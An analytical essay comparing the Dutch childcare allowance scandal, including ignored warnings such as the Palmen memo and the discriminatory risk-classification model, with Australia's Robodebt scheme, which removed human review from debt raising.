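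In August 2013 the Childcare directorate at Social Affairs, a policy department, told its minister, Lodewijk Asscher, about organisations that advertised free childcare to parents who had low incomes or had lost their jobs. The officials noted that the Council of State had confirmed that parents had to pay a contribution. They added that many in the ministry thought full repayment was a very harsh penalty for people who had acted out of ignorance.

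Asscher discussed the report with his staff on 19 August. He stressed that parents and businesses needed good information, but did not respond to the point about the penalty. He told the 2020 inquiry that he had read it as a description of how the law worked, and that in hindsight it would have been a good moment to ask whether the law was unjust. The directorate had proposed only better communication as a remedy, which made that question easy to miss.

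### The De Parel case and the attempt to change the rule

The one clear sign that frontline concerns influenced policy dates from the summer of 2014. The Benefits management team heard "from the work floor" about very high repayments by parents who had left part of their contribution unpaid. On 2 September it decided that staff could set the allowance proportionately in such cases, so for a short time managers agreed with staff. The director of Benefits, Gerard Blankestijn, said he reported this decision to Peter Veld, the director general of the Tax and Customs Administration.

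But senior tax officials believed that court rulings prevented them from reclaiming only the unpaid contribution, so they asked Social Affairs to change the law. At about the same time, Veld had to brief Eric Wiebes, Weekers's successor, about De Parel, a childcare organisation at the centre of another fraud case.

In the memorandum of 20 November 2014, Veld wrote that Benefits would not reopen allowances it had already settled for the years up to 2012, and that people might ask why it was not reclaiming everything it could. Veld also wrote that the tax service had told Social Affairs several times that full repayment could cause parents major financial difficulties. Wiebes took the memorandum mainly as a warning that the service was being "a bit too soft", but he also noticed the point about financial difficulties and asked in the margin why parents had to repay the whole amount and not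 just the contribution.

A second memorandum, on 11 December, proposed making proportionate awards the legal rule except in cases of fraud, so that a parent would in effect repay only the missing contribution. Wiebes agreed to telephone Asscher if officials at Social Affairs wanted to keep the existing rule.

On 30 January 2015 Martin Flier, the childcare director at Social Affairs, told Finance officials that the ministry would not propose a change. In notes for an earlier meeting, Social Affairs had defended the parents' contribution on the ground that childcare was not free. This did not really answer the proposal, under which parents would still have paid their share. Flier refused even though his own directorate had reported the unease about harsh penalties 17 months earlier, probably because the ministry was by then developing a new funding system for childcare. Asscher later conceded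 that parents already in difficulty did not stand to benefit from the new system.

The proposal never reached Asscher, although he had received a report of the tax service's concerns in December. Veld learned of the refusal in early February, but nobody told Wiebes, so he did not call Asscher. Wiebes told the inquiry that he had relied on people in his organisation to tell him when to call.

The Benefits management team decided in February 2015 to continue with proportionate awards anyway. The inquiry could not establish what happened to this decision, and the all-or-nothing approach lasted until 2019. In July 2015 Asscher received an official document stating that milder repayments were no longer a priority for Wiebes. Nobody has been able to say what this claim was based on, and Veld said he had never heard it from Wiebes.

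Wiebes wrote on another document in January 2016 that he still thought it reasonable to reclaim only the contributions. He called in the officials working on De Parel and, by his account, heard "an appalling stream of vitriol" about the parents and left convinced that the parents were malicious. His note supports his claim that he had doubts, though only his testimony describes the meeting. If he remembers it correctly, he questioned the policy and officials who knew the files persuaded him to drop his doubts, a reversal of the usual roles of minister and staff.

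### Pierre Niessen's refusal

Niessen worked in Oss from 2012 to 2016. He handled parents' objections to the interest that the tax service charged on allowance debts, not decisions about their right to the allowance. In about 2013 he noticed that the office was not really deciding these objections. He described the office's method under oath in another transcript, the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor* (2023).

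Staff registered a letter as an objection, replied as if the sender had only asked for information about the interest, and then closed the file as a completed objection. The standard reply did not address the person's arguments and left out the usual notice about appealing to a court within six weeks. Someone who learned of the right to appeal in the seventh week would have been too late, and the court would not have considered the substance of the case.

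Niessen refused to work this way. He told his supervisor to file an official complaint against him if he disagreed, and went on handling objections as he believed the law required. One woman asked him how she could owe interest when nobody had ruled on her objection to the debt itself. Niessen asked the responsible department for a copy of the ruling. There was none, so he cancelled the interest.

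By his own account, he raised the matter with everyone he could, including Blankestijn and Hans Leijtens, a later director general, and spoke to some people two or three times. He wrote up every conversation and gave the reports to those concerned, but nothing changed. One technical coordinator, an adviser on legal questions, told him that it was simply a management decision. In a 2015 email, a coordinator argued that people could still go to court without the notice, though that option was of little use to people who did not know about it.

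According to the chair at Niessen's hearing, the accountancy firm KPMG investigated his reports in 2021 and confirmed nearly all of them. The state secretary apologised because the service had not taken the reports seriously. KPMG could not investigate a fifth complaint because the documents were supposedly missing.

Niessen's experience fits the view that staff warned and were overruled. He identified a breach of the law, objected in writing and took his objection to the top of the organisation. His colleagues' behaviour fits less well. He testified that nobody agreed with the method but everyone else followed it because it was an order, apparently an oral one, since there was no written instruction. He said they did not discuss the consequences for the public at all. He thought time pressure mattered a great deal, because an office that might once have received ten objections a week suddenly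 received a few thousand.

### Sandra Palmen's memo

Few caseworkers could have made a legal argument like that of Niessen, who had previously handled objections at Customs. Most jobs at Benefits required only a basic vocational qualification, according to *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021), the accountancy firm PwC's reconstruction of the best-known Dutch warning. With rare exceptions, the operational teams had nobody with advanced legal or technical knowledge. Benefits did not have a technical coordinator of its own until September 2016, when it appointed Sandra Palmen, a lawyer from the traditional tax service.

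Later that year a member of the management team asked Palmen to examine CAF 11, a case where Benefits had stopped the allowance of a whole group of parents who used the same childminder centre. The National Ombudsman had just announced an investigation. On 8 March 2017 the Council of State ruled in favour of one of the parents. It found that Benefits had acted without the necessary care and had broken the rules on suspending payments. Palmen put her advice in writing two days later.

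She advised the managers to uphold the parents' complaint and offer compensation through a settlement in which the parents would give up further objections and appeals. She also told them to review how Benefits worked. She asked how they could have stopped the allowance of 300 people on the wrong legal basis, left objections unanswered for two years and then appealed against a court ruling despite the risks. She called the conduct of Benefits reprehensible and predicted strong criticism from the Ombudsman.

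Palmen thought Benefits had had a strong case against the childminder centre but had undermined it by treating the parents unlawfully. An internal review showed only in June 2019 that the original investigation was itself unsound. Her advice did not depend on whether the investigation was sound, because if Benefits had wronged the whole group by the way it stopped their payments, it could compensate them without first settling what each parent had done.

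One manager asked for a change before the memo went to Blankestijn. Palmen had written that nobody had involved her in the decision to appeal and that she would have advised against it. This was replaced with a statement only that a different choice could or should have been made. The change spared the people who had made the decision criticism but left the memo's advice intact. The memo alarmed the manager, who expected the matter to become exceptionally big and wanted Blankestijn to see the text that evening.

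The management team discussed the memo briefly on 14 March 2017, at an away day without a fixed agenda. The team ordered a review of working methods, which produced new process charts in June 2018. It also set up a working group to negotiate with González Pérez, the lawyer for some of the parents. The working group would not accept a collective settlement and insisted that each parent provide evidence of entitlement again.

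One manager told PwC that a settlement would have short-changed the parents because they would have lost the chance to object or appeal. This is a reasonable concern, but the parents' own lawyer wanted a collective settlement. She distrusted another round of paperwork because Benefits had previously left documents unprocessed, responded late and disputed what counted as proof. The lawyer suspended the talks in June. Palmen, who had taken part in them, told the 2020 inquiry that she had not felt that anyone was trying to find a solution.

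Blankestijn did not show the memo to his director general. He said he wanted to wait for the Ombudsman because he thought the Ombudsman's investigation and the court ruling carried more weight. Nearly all the CAF 11 parents received compensation, but not until December 2019. In written answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the government later called the memo a very apt analysis and agreed that following it properly would have spared people much suffering.

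### How the memo came to light

In June 2019, when it had become clear that the CAF 11 investigation was weak, the state secretary Menno Snel asked whether anyone had expressed doubts before. A colleague who knew Palmen asked her, and on 4 June she sent the memo. Officials mentioned it in one of the factsheets they were preparing for Snel and discussed the factsheets with him the next day. On 7 June they dropped the one that mentioned the memo and gave its number to a factsheet on another subject.

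PwC found no clear explanation for why the memo was left out. Several people it interviewed thought officials had omitted it because it had never reached the top of the organisation. One official had also asked a colleague not to circulate the memo or save it in the ministry's document system, and later said this was to keep the reconstruction of the memo's path clean.

Much the same happened in August 2020, when Palmen sent the memo to the employee who was collecting documents for the first parliamentary inquiry. The employee did not forward it, because the request covered only documents that had reached the deputy director general or someone more senior, and Benefits had failed to pass the warning up to that level.

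Members of parliament eventually found the reference in the factsheet the ministry had archived. Pieter Omtzigt asked for the memo, and on 20 October 2020 the House received a version without the most important passages. The inquiry committee obtained the full text a week later. The government sent it to the whole House on 4 December, after a committee member read out parts of the legal advice at a public hearing.

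The prime minister then promised an independent investigation. PwC interviewed 38 current and former officials and ministers and examined the digital records of 53. It found that 24 employees had received the memo by email before mid-October 2020. It found no sign that the memo had left Benefits before June 2019 or that anyone had ever given it to Snel, to the finance minister, Wopke Hoekstra, or to the two most senior officials.

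PwC's findings are limited to the evidence that survived. One former manager refused to be interviewed, and Snel would not let PwC examine his private telephone, which he said contained no work correspondence. At least one paper copy of the memo existed, and PwC could not determine who else had held one. Members of the working group disagreed about whether they had seen the memo. Snel very probably did not receive the memo itself, but he may well have seen it mentioned in the factsheet.

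### Which warnings were rejected, and which were lost

| Warning | Who gave it | Highest level it is known to have reached | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2013: full repayment is too harsh | Policy officials at Social Affairs | Asscher, the minister | He did not respond to it |
| Summer 2014: repayments are very high | Unnamed staff at Benefits | Veld, the director general | Managers agreed, but their decision disappeared |
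| December 2014: reclaim only the missing contribution | Senior tax officials | Wiebes, the state secretary | Officials at Social Affairs rejected it |
| About 2013 to 2016: objections go undecided | Niessen, an objection handler | Leijtens, a director general, by Niessen's account | Managers kept the method |
| 2015: group checks also hit innocent parents | Leading tax officials | No evidence that it reached a minister | It vanished from a list of action points |
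| March 2017: compensate the CAF 11 parents | Palmen, a lawyer | Blankestijn, the director of Benefits | Managers rejected the settlement and did not file the memo |

"Overruled" fairly describes what happened to the December 2014 proposal, Niessen's reports and Palmen's advice, but not the other three. The 2015 warning was in effect never given. The tax service's leaders noted that politicians should hear about a "dilemma", because checking whole groups also harmed parents who had done nothing wrong. The item stayed on their list for a long time and then disappeared. Wiebes cannot remember anyone telling him about it.

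Other senior officials say they were worried, but left little evidence of it. Hans Blokpoel, a former general director, testified that the tax service's entire leadership had felt sick to the stomach about the effects of the hard line on fraud. According to the tax news site Nextens, the committee's chair replied that he had found no trace of this in the documents. The committee also found that tax officials had not explicitly pressed Weekers or Wiebes to raise the matter with the other ministry. Some officials may have been more worried than they wrote in their memoranda, but a minister could act only on what they told him.

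Weekers and Wiebes complained of a "layer of loam" that kept information from reaching them. The complaint was partly justified. When Wiebes took office in early 2014, the handover lasted one weekend, there was no handover file, and fraud took up only a small part of his briefing note. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor van dhr. Wiebes* (2020) records his testimony that the note did not present fraud as a problem. But the complaint also suits ministers who want to explain why they did nothing. By the end of 2014, Wiebes had read about the damage to parents, and his notes show that he understood it.

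Changes of minister also cannot explain why Benefits itself forgot. Blankestijn was its director from September 2011 to December 2018, according to the record of his second hearing (Tweede Kamer, 2023). He was in charge when the management team accepted proportionate awards in 2014 and when it considered Palmen's memo in 2017, and Niessen says he warned Blankestijn between those dates. The 2024 report of the Dutch House of Representatives concluded that the executive had been too oblivious to the human impact of its decisions. Some members of the executive had seen that impact clearly but failed to follow through on it.

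### Missing records and missing voices

The 2020 committee found substandard information management at every ministry it examined. The Palmen memo, for example, had no date, addressee or signature, and nobody sent it to the management team's secretary. The minutes of the away day mention the lost court case but not the memo, and PwC found no minutes of the working group. When auditors searched for CAF 11 documents in 2018, they checked the names of files and folders but not their contents. PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het memo Palmen* adds that the employee who supplied documents for a later government audit had never received the minutes of the away day.

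Because of these gaps, officials who say they warned a minister often cannot prove it, though the lack of a document does not prove that the minister was not warned. The committee, for example, could not be sure which presentations officials had given Wiebes about De Parel in 2016.

The problem is worse for frontline staff, who probably put less in writing. The surviving record of the summer 2014 warnings is little more than a reference to signals from the work floor, with no names of those who gave them and no indication of how many there were. Veringmeier estimated that Benefits had about 600 permanent employees and 600 temporary workers, and Niessen's testimony cannot show how many of them objected.

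The government withheld some documents under an exception that protects officials' "personal policy views", and the committee found that it regularly applied this exception too broadly. An official's objection to a policy is almost by definition a personal view, so the papers most likely to record dissent were among the easiest to withhold.

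## The view that Robodebt was built to run without human review

Pierre Niessen could refuse to close objections unanswered because they came to him. On another view of Robodebt, few Australian officials had that chance, so their courage or indifference made little difference. DHS had designed the online version so that most cases would go from a data match to a demand for money without an official deciding anything. The Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, supports this reading in the overview that barnoldlaw reprints, where she wrote that the aim was "to reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement" on the department's side.

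### What a compliance officer did before 2015

*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Richard Glenn (2017), gives the fullest description of the old review. The departments deceived the Ombudsman's office, which undermines the report's finding that the scheme was lawful. The report's description of procedure is more reliable because it draws on DHS's internal instructions and on complaints that the office investigated.

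Each year the match with tax records produced about 300,000 likely overpayments. DHS ranked them by risk, using factors such as the size of the discrepancy and how long the person had been on benefit that year. It gave compliance officers only the 20,000 or so highest-risk cases, because investigating the rest by hand would have cost too much.

An officer could often clear up a discrepancy without asking for any documents. Someone might have told Centrelink they worked at "Maccas", for example, while the tax record gave the company's formal name. A search of the business register would show that these were the same job. An employer might also report one long period of employment for a student who worked for two weeks in each holiday, and a conversation with the student would reveal the gaps.

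If an overpayment still looked likely, the officer sent a legal notice requiring the person to produce payslips or similar records. If the records did not arrive or were inconclusive, the officer used the department's legal powers to obtain fortnightly payroll records from the employer. The officer then entered the figures into a debt calculator.

Before Robodebt, a DHS guideline let officers average an annual income figure only after they had tried "every possible means" of finding the actual income. It warned that averaging could give the wrong result for someone who had worked for only part of the year, an error that Robodebt went on to make on a large scale.

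Under the old review, DHS normally had to establish what someone had earned before it claimed money from them. A former recipient who ignored the notice without a reasonable excuse still risked up to 12 months in prison, and a current one could lose their payment. Officers also did not decide everything case by case, because until early 2017 DHS automatically added the 10 per cent penalty to most debts, including those from manual reviews.

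### What the OCI changed

Holmes identified five differences between this procedure and Robodebt. The table applies them to the OCI as it ran from September 2016.

| | Review before 2015 | OCI |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the tax data | A reason to open the file | The main evidence of income, enough for a debt even if nobody had confirmed it |
| Who had to find the pay records | The officer, from the recipient and then the employer | The recipient |
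| Use of averaging | Limited, and often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic if the recipient supplied nothing that DHS accepted |
| Who handled the case | A compliance officer | In most cases, only the online system and the recipient |
| Period under review | One year at a time | Several years together, going back about five |

The second row matters most for the burden of proof. In *Operation Myrtleford*, the National Anti-Corruption Commission describes the OCI as inviting recipients to rebut an inference that they had under-reported their income. Before 2015, a discrepancy led DHS to look for evidence of a debt, but under the OCI, DHS treated the discrepancy itself as proof of a debt unless the recipient could show otherwise.

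It was also much harder for the recipient than for DHS to find the evidence. DHS could compel an employer to hand over payroll records, which a former employee could not do, but it no longer used this power. Glenn considered it unfair to expect people to collect evidence from several years earlier when they had not been warned to keep it.

Someone who never saw the letter could end up in debt without any official looking at the case. The system gave the person 21 days to respond online, sent a reminder with a new deadline, and raised a debt by averaging once that deadline had passed.

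This happened to a woman Glenn calls Ms B. She had received a benefit for six weeks in 2010–11 before starting a full-time job. In October 2016, while she was overseas, DHS wrote to her at her parents' address, where she had not lived for years. The system raised a debt of A$1,441.64. After she returned and contacted Centrelink, a compliance officer reassessed the debt by hand and reduced it to A$267.51.

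People who did go online often fared little better. Parliament of Australia's *Communicating with Centrelink*, a chapter from a Senate committee's report, describes a parent with many years in the public sector who found some of the questions nonsensical when completing the form with a daughter. The form would not let people continue without an answer, so they guessed. Before 2015, someone who didn't understand a question could have asked the officer handling the case.

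### Why the savings depended on removing officers

Finding out what someone had earned in each fortnight was the expensive part of a review. In July 2017, Meers, Durvasula and other members of the Ombudsman's staff explained how DHS avoided this cost. They wrote in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* that the decision to average tax data was "fundamental to the efficiency and scale of the system", because officers no longer had to obtain payroll records.

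The decision to use averaging was therefore hardly separate from the decision to remove officers. If the system had needed real fortnightly figures, every unanswered letter would have left a case that only an officer could finish, and the 2015 pilots suggested that most letters would go unanswered. Using an average in place of the missing figures allowed the system to finish those cases without an officer.

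At the old rate of 20,000 a year, the 866,857 reviews in the original plan would have taken about 43 years. DHS expected them to save A$1.1 billion before costs, or roughly A$1,270 each. Having an officer pursue an employer for records would probably have cost a fair part of that saving.

The remaining files were also likely to be worth less. Holmes pointed out that the 20,000 files officers had already reviewed for each of those years had probably yielded most of the money. This was a reason to doubt the forecast savings, and it meant that reviewing the rest could pay only if each review cost very little.

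In full operation, the OCI sent as many notices in a week as officers had reviewed files in a year. DHS expected to carry out around 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, about 39 times the old number. The weekly and yearly figures are not quite comparable, because sending a notice did not complete a review and some recipients explained the discrepancy and owed nothing. Still, no plausible increase in staff could have kept the old procedure going at that speed.

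DHS had turned income averaging from a last resort into the usual outcome. By 27 January 2017, 76 per cent of the people subject to the OCI owed debts based on it. This figure does not show how many of them had no contact with an official, because someone could speak to an official and still have part of their income averaged.

Glenn drew some reassurance from the share of people who were cleared, which seemed about the same under the OCI as under manual review. About 20 per cent of the people contacted under the OCI turned out to have no debt once they had explained the discrepancy. Under manual review between 2007 and 2010, the share of cases that DHS dropped after contacting the person had ranged from about 17 to 25 per cent.

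It is weak evidence, though. The OCI could clear only people who responded, while officers had contacted the employer when the recipient did not help. Officers had also worked on the riskiest files, so a careful check of less suspicious ones should have cleared a larger share of people. The similar rate suggests that the OCI failed to clear many who owed nothing.

### What was left for staff to do

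DHS recruited more staff and moved others from elsewhere to support the launch, but assigned most of them to help recipients use the system. Staff in call centres and local offices were to answer general questions, help people register online and pass those with difficulties to a specialist compliance line.

DHS made that line hard to find. Holmes found that, after receiving "behavioural insights" advice, the employees who set up the system deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. The number appeared in letters only from 20 January 2017, after the Ombudsman's office recommended it. By February it had moved to the back page, in ordinary type.

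Many people therefore rang Centrelink's general numbers, where they waited longer and reached staff who knew less about the OCI. DHS had told these staff to direct callers to the online system first and to refer anyone who was struggling to the compliance line, but the complaints suggest the second instruction often had little effect. Many complainants' files contained a standard note with a request for staff to refer the person to their online account, and Glenn thought this might have led staff to do so without considering the person's circumstances.

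Some staff tried to help but could not explain the debt. One man, Mr J, spent more than 47 minutes on the phone about a debt of A$92.28. The staff member concluded that there seemed to be an error and that Mr J did not need to do anything more. Two days later, Mr J received a letter telling him to pay. DHS later removed the debt after he gave his earnings verbally.

Compliance officers knew more, but they may have faced a more serious restriction. According to the whistleblower's January 2017 summary, quoted by Self Employed Australia, officers were "not allowed to check the results of the automated system against evidence previously provided". This was also Colleen Taylor's complaint about the manual version a year earlier.

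Another complainant, Ms H, left a job in November 2010 and told Centrelink this when she claimed benefits. Centrelink confirmed it with the employer that December. Six years later, the OCI spread her earnings from that job over the whole financial year and, with income from a second employer also under review, raised a debt of A$5,874.53.

Ms H then uploaded bank statements and an employment contract, but a compliance officer decided that she had worked for the employer all year. By her account, an officer told her in December 2016 that nothing could be done without payslips and a separation certificate, and that she was responsible for contacting the employer. A debt collector had already demanded the full amount. A manual reassessment finally reduced the debt to zero on 18 January 2017.

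DHS accepted that staff had made several errors in this case, and Glenn attributed them partly to poor training. Neither cited a ban on checking old evidence. However, the Ombudsman recommended that DHS consult its own records when someone said they had left a job. This suggests that, even without a formal ban, officers did not routinely make this check, which would have saved Ms H months of trouble.

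### From caseworkers to system designers

The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the best-known account of the kind of discretion that officers had before 2015. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), he argued that rules do not fit every situation, so officials who deal directly with the public, such as welfare workers and police officers, have to use their judgement. The decisions and routines they use to handle doubt and pressure, he wrote, "effectively become the public policies they carry out". A compliance officer who wrote off a debt because Centrelink's procedures had misled the recipient was making policy in this sense.

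Lipsky did not think such discretion could ever disappear entirely. The Dutch public administration scholars Bovens and Zouridis (2002) argued in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that in large agencies handling routine cases, computers had largely moved it elsewhere.

Bovens and Zouridis use the Dutch student grants office as one of their examples. Officials there once knew many of the students and decided each grant personally. This let them consider individual circumstances, but it also let them give a girl less money because she could sew her own clothes. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for the decisions but mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. By around 2000 students were entering their own data, and officials were ceasing to handle individual applications. Bovens and Zouridis call these three stages street-level, screen-level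 and system-level bureaucracy.

In a system-level bureaucracy, discretion belongs to the people who turn the law into software. For instance, they must decide how to define a vague term, and their definition applies to everyone. The only staff who still deal with the public are information officers, help-desk workers and those who handle complaints and objections.

This description closely matches the OCI, which launched 14 years later. The OCI's designers decided how far a recipient's answer could depart from the tax data before the system flagged it, and what would happen to people who gave no answer. The missing telephone number also has a precedent in the Dutch agency that collected traffic fines, which at first left its number off penalty notices because it did not want people to contact it.

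The theory fits Robodebt less well in two respects. Bovens and Zouridis thought that automation made the application of the law almost perfect, and worried mainly that it would be too rigid in unusual cases. The OCI instead departed from the law, and did so in very ordinary cases, such as those of people who had worked for part of the year.

The difference probably comes from the data. A speed camera records the fact a fine depends on, but an annual tax figure does not show a person's income for each fortnight. The income test was easy to program, and Meers and colleagues note that Centrelink already ran an automated service that calculated people's payments from the earnings they reported each fortnight. That service used recent figures that people had reason to keep, but automation went wrong in the OCI when it had to work without the facts the law required.

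The other difficulty is that the decisive choices in Robodebt came from managers in DHS's compliance division and the ministers who approved their proposal, while Bovens and Zouridis had in mind system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts. The legal policy staff at DSS had advised against averaging. Most of the discretion that officers lost seems to have gone to their own superiors rather than to programmers.

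### How much power officers kept

Officers kept more power than the strongest version of this view implies. When the OCI did not accept a recipient's evidence, it generated an "error" for a compliance officer to review. The officer could fix the problem and return the case to the system, or assess the evidence manually. Staff could also enter figures for people by phone, and recipients could ask for a reassessment or an internal review at any time.

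In six of the complaints that Glenn describes, including those of Ms B and Ms H, these reassessments reduced the total debt from A$20,597 to A$1,717, or by about 92 per cent. The six people had complained to the Ombudsman, and the report uses their cases to illustrate problems, so the cases don't indicate how often other debts were wrong or by how much. But they do show that DHS staff had the authority to correct a false debt once they had the right information.

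Officers had lost the chance to act before DHS raised a debt. Under the OCI they normally became involved only if the recipient disputed something or the system rejected an answer, and by then a debt collector might already be demanding payment. Even a conscientious officer could do nothing for someone who had never received the letter, or who had paid a false debt without question. An officer who cancelled one debt could not stop the system from making the same mistake in the next case.

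In February 2017, DHS brought officers back into more cases. A case now went to an officer if the recipient disputed any part of the assessment or could not provide payslips or bank statements. DHS was also to try to phone people who had not answered its reminders. Ms H would probably have reached an officer sooner under these rules. But DHS kept averaging the income of people who did not respond, so the changes did not restore the old requirement to find out what someone had earned before raising a debt.

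A right to human review on request would have had the same weakness. Bovens and Zouridis suggested that agencies could guarantee this right and publish the rules built into their software. In 2023 the Robodebt Royal Commission similarly recommended a clear path to review for people affected by automated decisions, publication of the rules and algorithms, and a body to audit them. Publication might well have exposed averaging earlier. But the OCI already offered reassessment to those who asked, and many of the people it harmed did not know they needed to ask.

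## The view that Dutch officials kept checking but no longer questioned the result

Benefits gave suspicious applications to a caseworker without parents having to ask. The caseworker requested documents, read them and decided. Critics argue that these checks protected parents very little. They say some were formalities that almost never changed the outcome, and others were worse because officials who already thought a parent was cheating searched the paperwork for a reason to refuse.

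### How the risk-classification model selected an application

Benefits started using its risk-classification model in 2013. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes the model in the most detail. The director of Benefits told the authority that the model was meant to catch mistakes while Benefits was still paying advances, so that parents would not face a large repayment later. The aim was sensible because late checks had caused much of the trouble in earlier years.

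An application went through these steps:

1. Benefits trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The training produced a scorecard, which assigned points to several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare.
2. The model applied the scorecard to each new application or change and calculated a risk score between 0 and 1. The more an application resembled earlier incorrect ones, the higher its score. It took several indicators together to produce a high score.
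3. Benefits approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a caseworker.
4. The caseworker could hold back the payment and usually asked the parent for supporting documents.
5. If the caseworker accepted the documents in whole or in part, Benefits paid the allowance, including any arrears.

The number of people this affected is uncertain. One employee said caseworkers received the 100 highest-scoring applications from each monthly run, which would be 1,200 a year in a system with about 583,000 households. Benefits said that in principle caseworkers checked every application with a score above 0.8, which could have been many more. If the lower figure is right, the model can explain only a small part of a scandal that affected tens of thousands of parents. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the best-known critique of the model, also describes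 it as a small but important part of the scandal.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. On the May 2018 scorecard, one answer added 8 points and the other subtracted 1. The 8 points presumably went to applicants who were not Dutch, because the director said not being Dutch raised the risk. The government argued that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty International replied, convincingly, that scoring people on whether they are Dutch is scoring them on nationality.

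Nationality has some bearing on entitlement, since a foreign parent must be living in the Netherlands lawfully. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that the citizenship indicator was unnecessary and discriminatory. It later fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawful uses of nationality data, as Computable reported. Benefits had dropped the indicator in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors.

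### What the caseworker knew

Caseworkers could not see which indicators had produced a high score. The tax service confirmed in writing to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that the official handling a case did not know why the system had selected it. Caseworkers would also have found it hard to learn about the citizenship indicator elsewhere. In July 2017 the tax service told the authority that it did not use nationality to select parents for extra checks, and the director did not correct this until April 2019.

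Suppose the model selected an application partly because the childcare was 40 kilometres from the family's home. An official who knew this could ask the parent about it, learn that the childcare was next to the parent's workplace, and close the file. Without knowing this, an official had to check everything, including the contract, hours, invoices and proof of payment.

A search this wide was likely to find a fault, because childcare allowance had more conditions than other benefits and records were often poor. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' 2020 report, a government project to improve childminder agencies began with the knowledge that about 80 per cent of them had no timesheets. If a caseworker found that a timesheet was missing, this would seem to confirm the model's selection of the parent, even though a random check might have found the same fault.

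The model may also have learned from such findings, because Benefits kept adding new examples of correct and incorrect applications. Caseworkers' decisions probably determined how each example was classified. If so, a strict official's refusals would have led the model to select more parents like the ones refused.

This shows that caseworkers lacked some of the information they needed for a proper human review. It doesn't show that they always refused the applications the model selected, since they had the authority to approve them. The evidence that officials were checking cases without questioning the result is stronger in the CAF cases, where the outcomes are known.

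### The parents in CAF 11

CAF, the team set up in 2013 to pursue organisers of benefit fraud, investigated tips about childcare organisations and made recommendations. It had no power to stop anyone's allowance; Benefits decided what to do about the parents. The Dutch House of Representatives found that investigations of childcare organisations hardly ever led to criminal proceedings but often led Benefits to stop the parents' allowances.

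CAF 11 began with two tips about Dadim, an agency that matched parents with childminders and passed on the parents' payments. The tips came in 2011 from the municipal health service, which inspects childcare. In late 2013 inspectors visited 16 of the childminders according to the parliamentary inquiry, or 20 according to the National Ombudsman's investigators. The investigators' report, *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017), records that many of the childminders' timesheets were missing or did not match the agency's. However, the parents' lawyer had seen seven inspection reports that mentioned no faults.

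The inspectors advised Benefits to invite each parent to a tax office with documents and use these to judge each claim individually. Benefits asked for documents only after it had decided to end the payments. The parliamentary inquiry established the April date in the table below, and the other dates come from van den Berg and colleagues.

| Date in 2014 | What officials did |
|---|---|
| 10 April | Benefits' enforcement management team decided to stop the parents' allowances |
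| 21 May | Inspectors examined the agency's records |
| 9 July | Benefits entered 1 September in its system as the end date for the allowances |
| 15 July | A first letter told parents that they would receive no more allowance for 2014 |
| 21 July | A second letter asked them for documents |
| 21 August | A formal decision limited their entitlement to January to August |
| 20 October | A letter told them they had no entitlement for any of 2014 |
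| 21 November | A formal decision confirmed this |

The April decision affected about 302 parents, according to the parliamentary inquiry. The Ombudsman's investigators used the agency's figure of 232, which Benefits could neither confirm nor deny. The team member who issued the order also worked for CAF, and the form gave either no reasons or inadequate ones. After the visit in May, the tax service consulted its criminal investigators and the public prosecutors, who saw no evidence of fraud at the agency, but Benefits still went ahead.

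The law required officials to ask a parent for information first and send a reminder if necessary. They could suspend payment if they had a serious and specific reason for suspicion, and end the allowance only once they had established that the parent was not entitled to it. In CAF 11 they ended the allowance first and asked for information afterwards, skipping the steps in between. Benefits said it wanted to stop parents from "creating" the evidence. The investigators did not accept this, because someone could forge a document at any stage.

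The parents' visits to the tax office show that two officials could treat the same documents differently. One counter clerk looked through a couple's papers and noted that they seemed to be the right ones and were neatly presented. The clerk told the couple that this was no guarantee and asked colleagues to call if anything was missing. But Benefits gave no parent in the case a second chance to supply documents. It had also put a note in the parents' files telling staff to promise them nothing and to say only that officials were still assessing the information.

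After looking at the documents, Benefits confirmed the end of the allowance for nearly all the parents. Its letters did not tell them which papers were missing or wrong. Benefits later conceded that it should have given better reasons, but maintained that parents could have identified the problems from their own records, though with difficulty.

Benefits also helped to create the fault for which it reclaimed the money. Without the allowance, many parents could not pay for childcare from September onwards. Benefits held that they had therefore lost their entitlement for January to August as well, so under the all-or-nothing approach it reclaimed the allowance for those eight months. In many cases it also reclaimed allowances from 2012 or 2013. In March 2017 the Council of State ruled that one of the parents had been entitled to the allowance for January to August.

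When parents reapplied, the system rejected applications with a start date of 1 September because the old allowance ended that day. According to Benefits, the system would have accepted a start date of 2 September, but Benefits deliberately did not tell the parents this because it doubted that their existing claims were lawful. The lawyer disputed that such applications got through.

Parents lodged 390 objections, and Benefits missed the legal deadline in 41 per cent of them, by an average of 18 months. The Dutch House of Representatives also found that the officials who dealt with objections in group cases were not independent of the official who made the first decision. So although officials handled a parent's file at least three times, none of these occasions gave the parent much protection.

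### The 80/20 assumption

The senior officials responsible for CAF knew that its method would harm innocent people. In its first report, in 2013, the tax service's anti-fraud management team wrote that the innocent would suffer with the guilty and that the service should prevent this as far as possible, but did not explain how.

In February 2014 Hans Blokpoel, the general director of the tax service, told the team that about 80 per cent of a suspect organisation's clients were "bad" and 20 per cent "good". He later testified that this was an assumption with no particular evidence and that he had meant it as a warning. Peter Veld, the director general, nevertheless accepted the approach, and the plan to tell politicians about it was never carried out.

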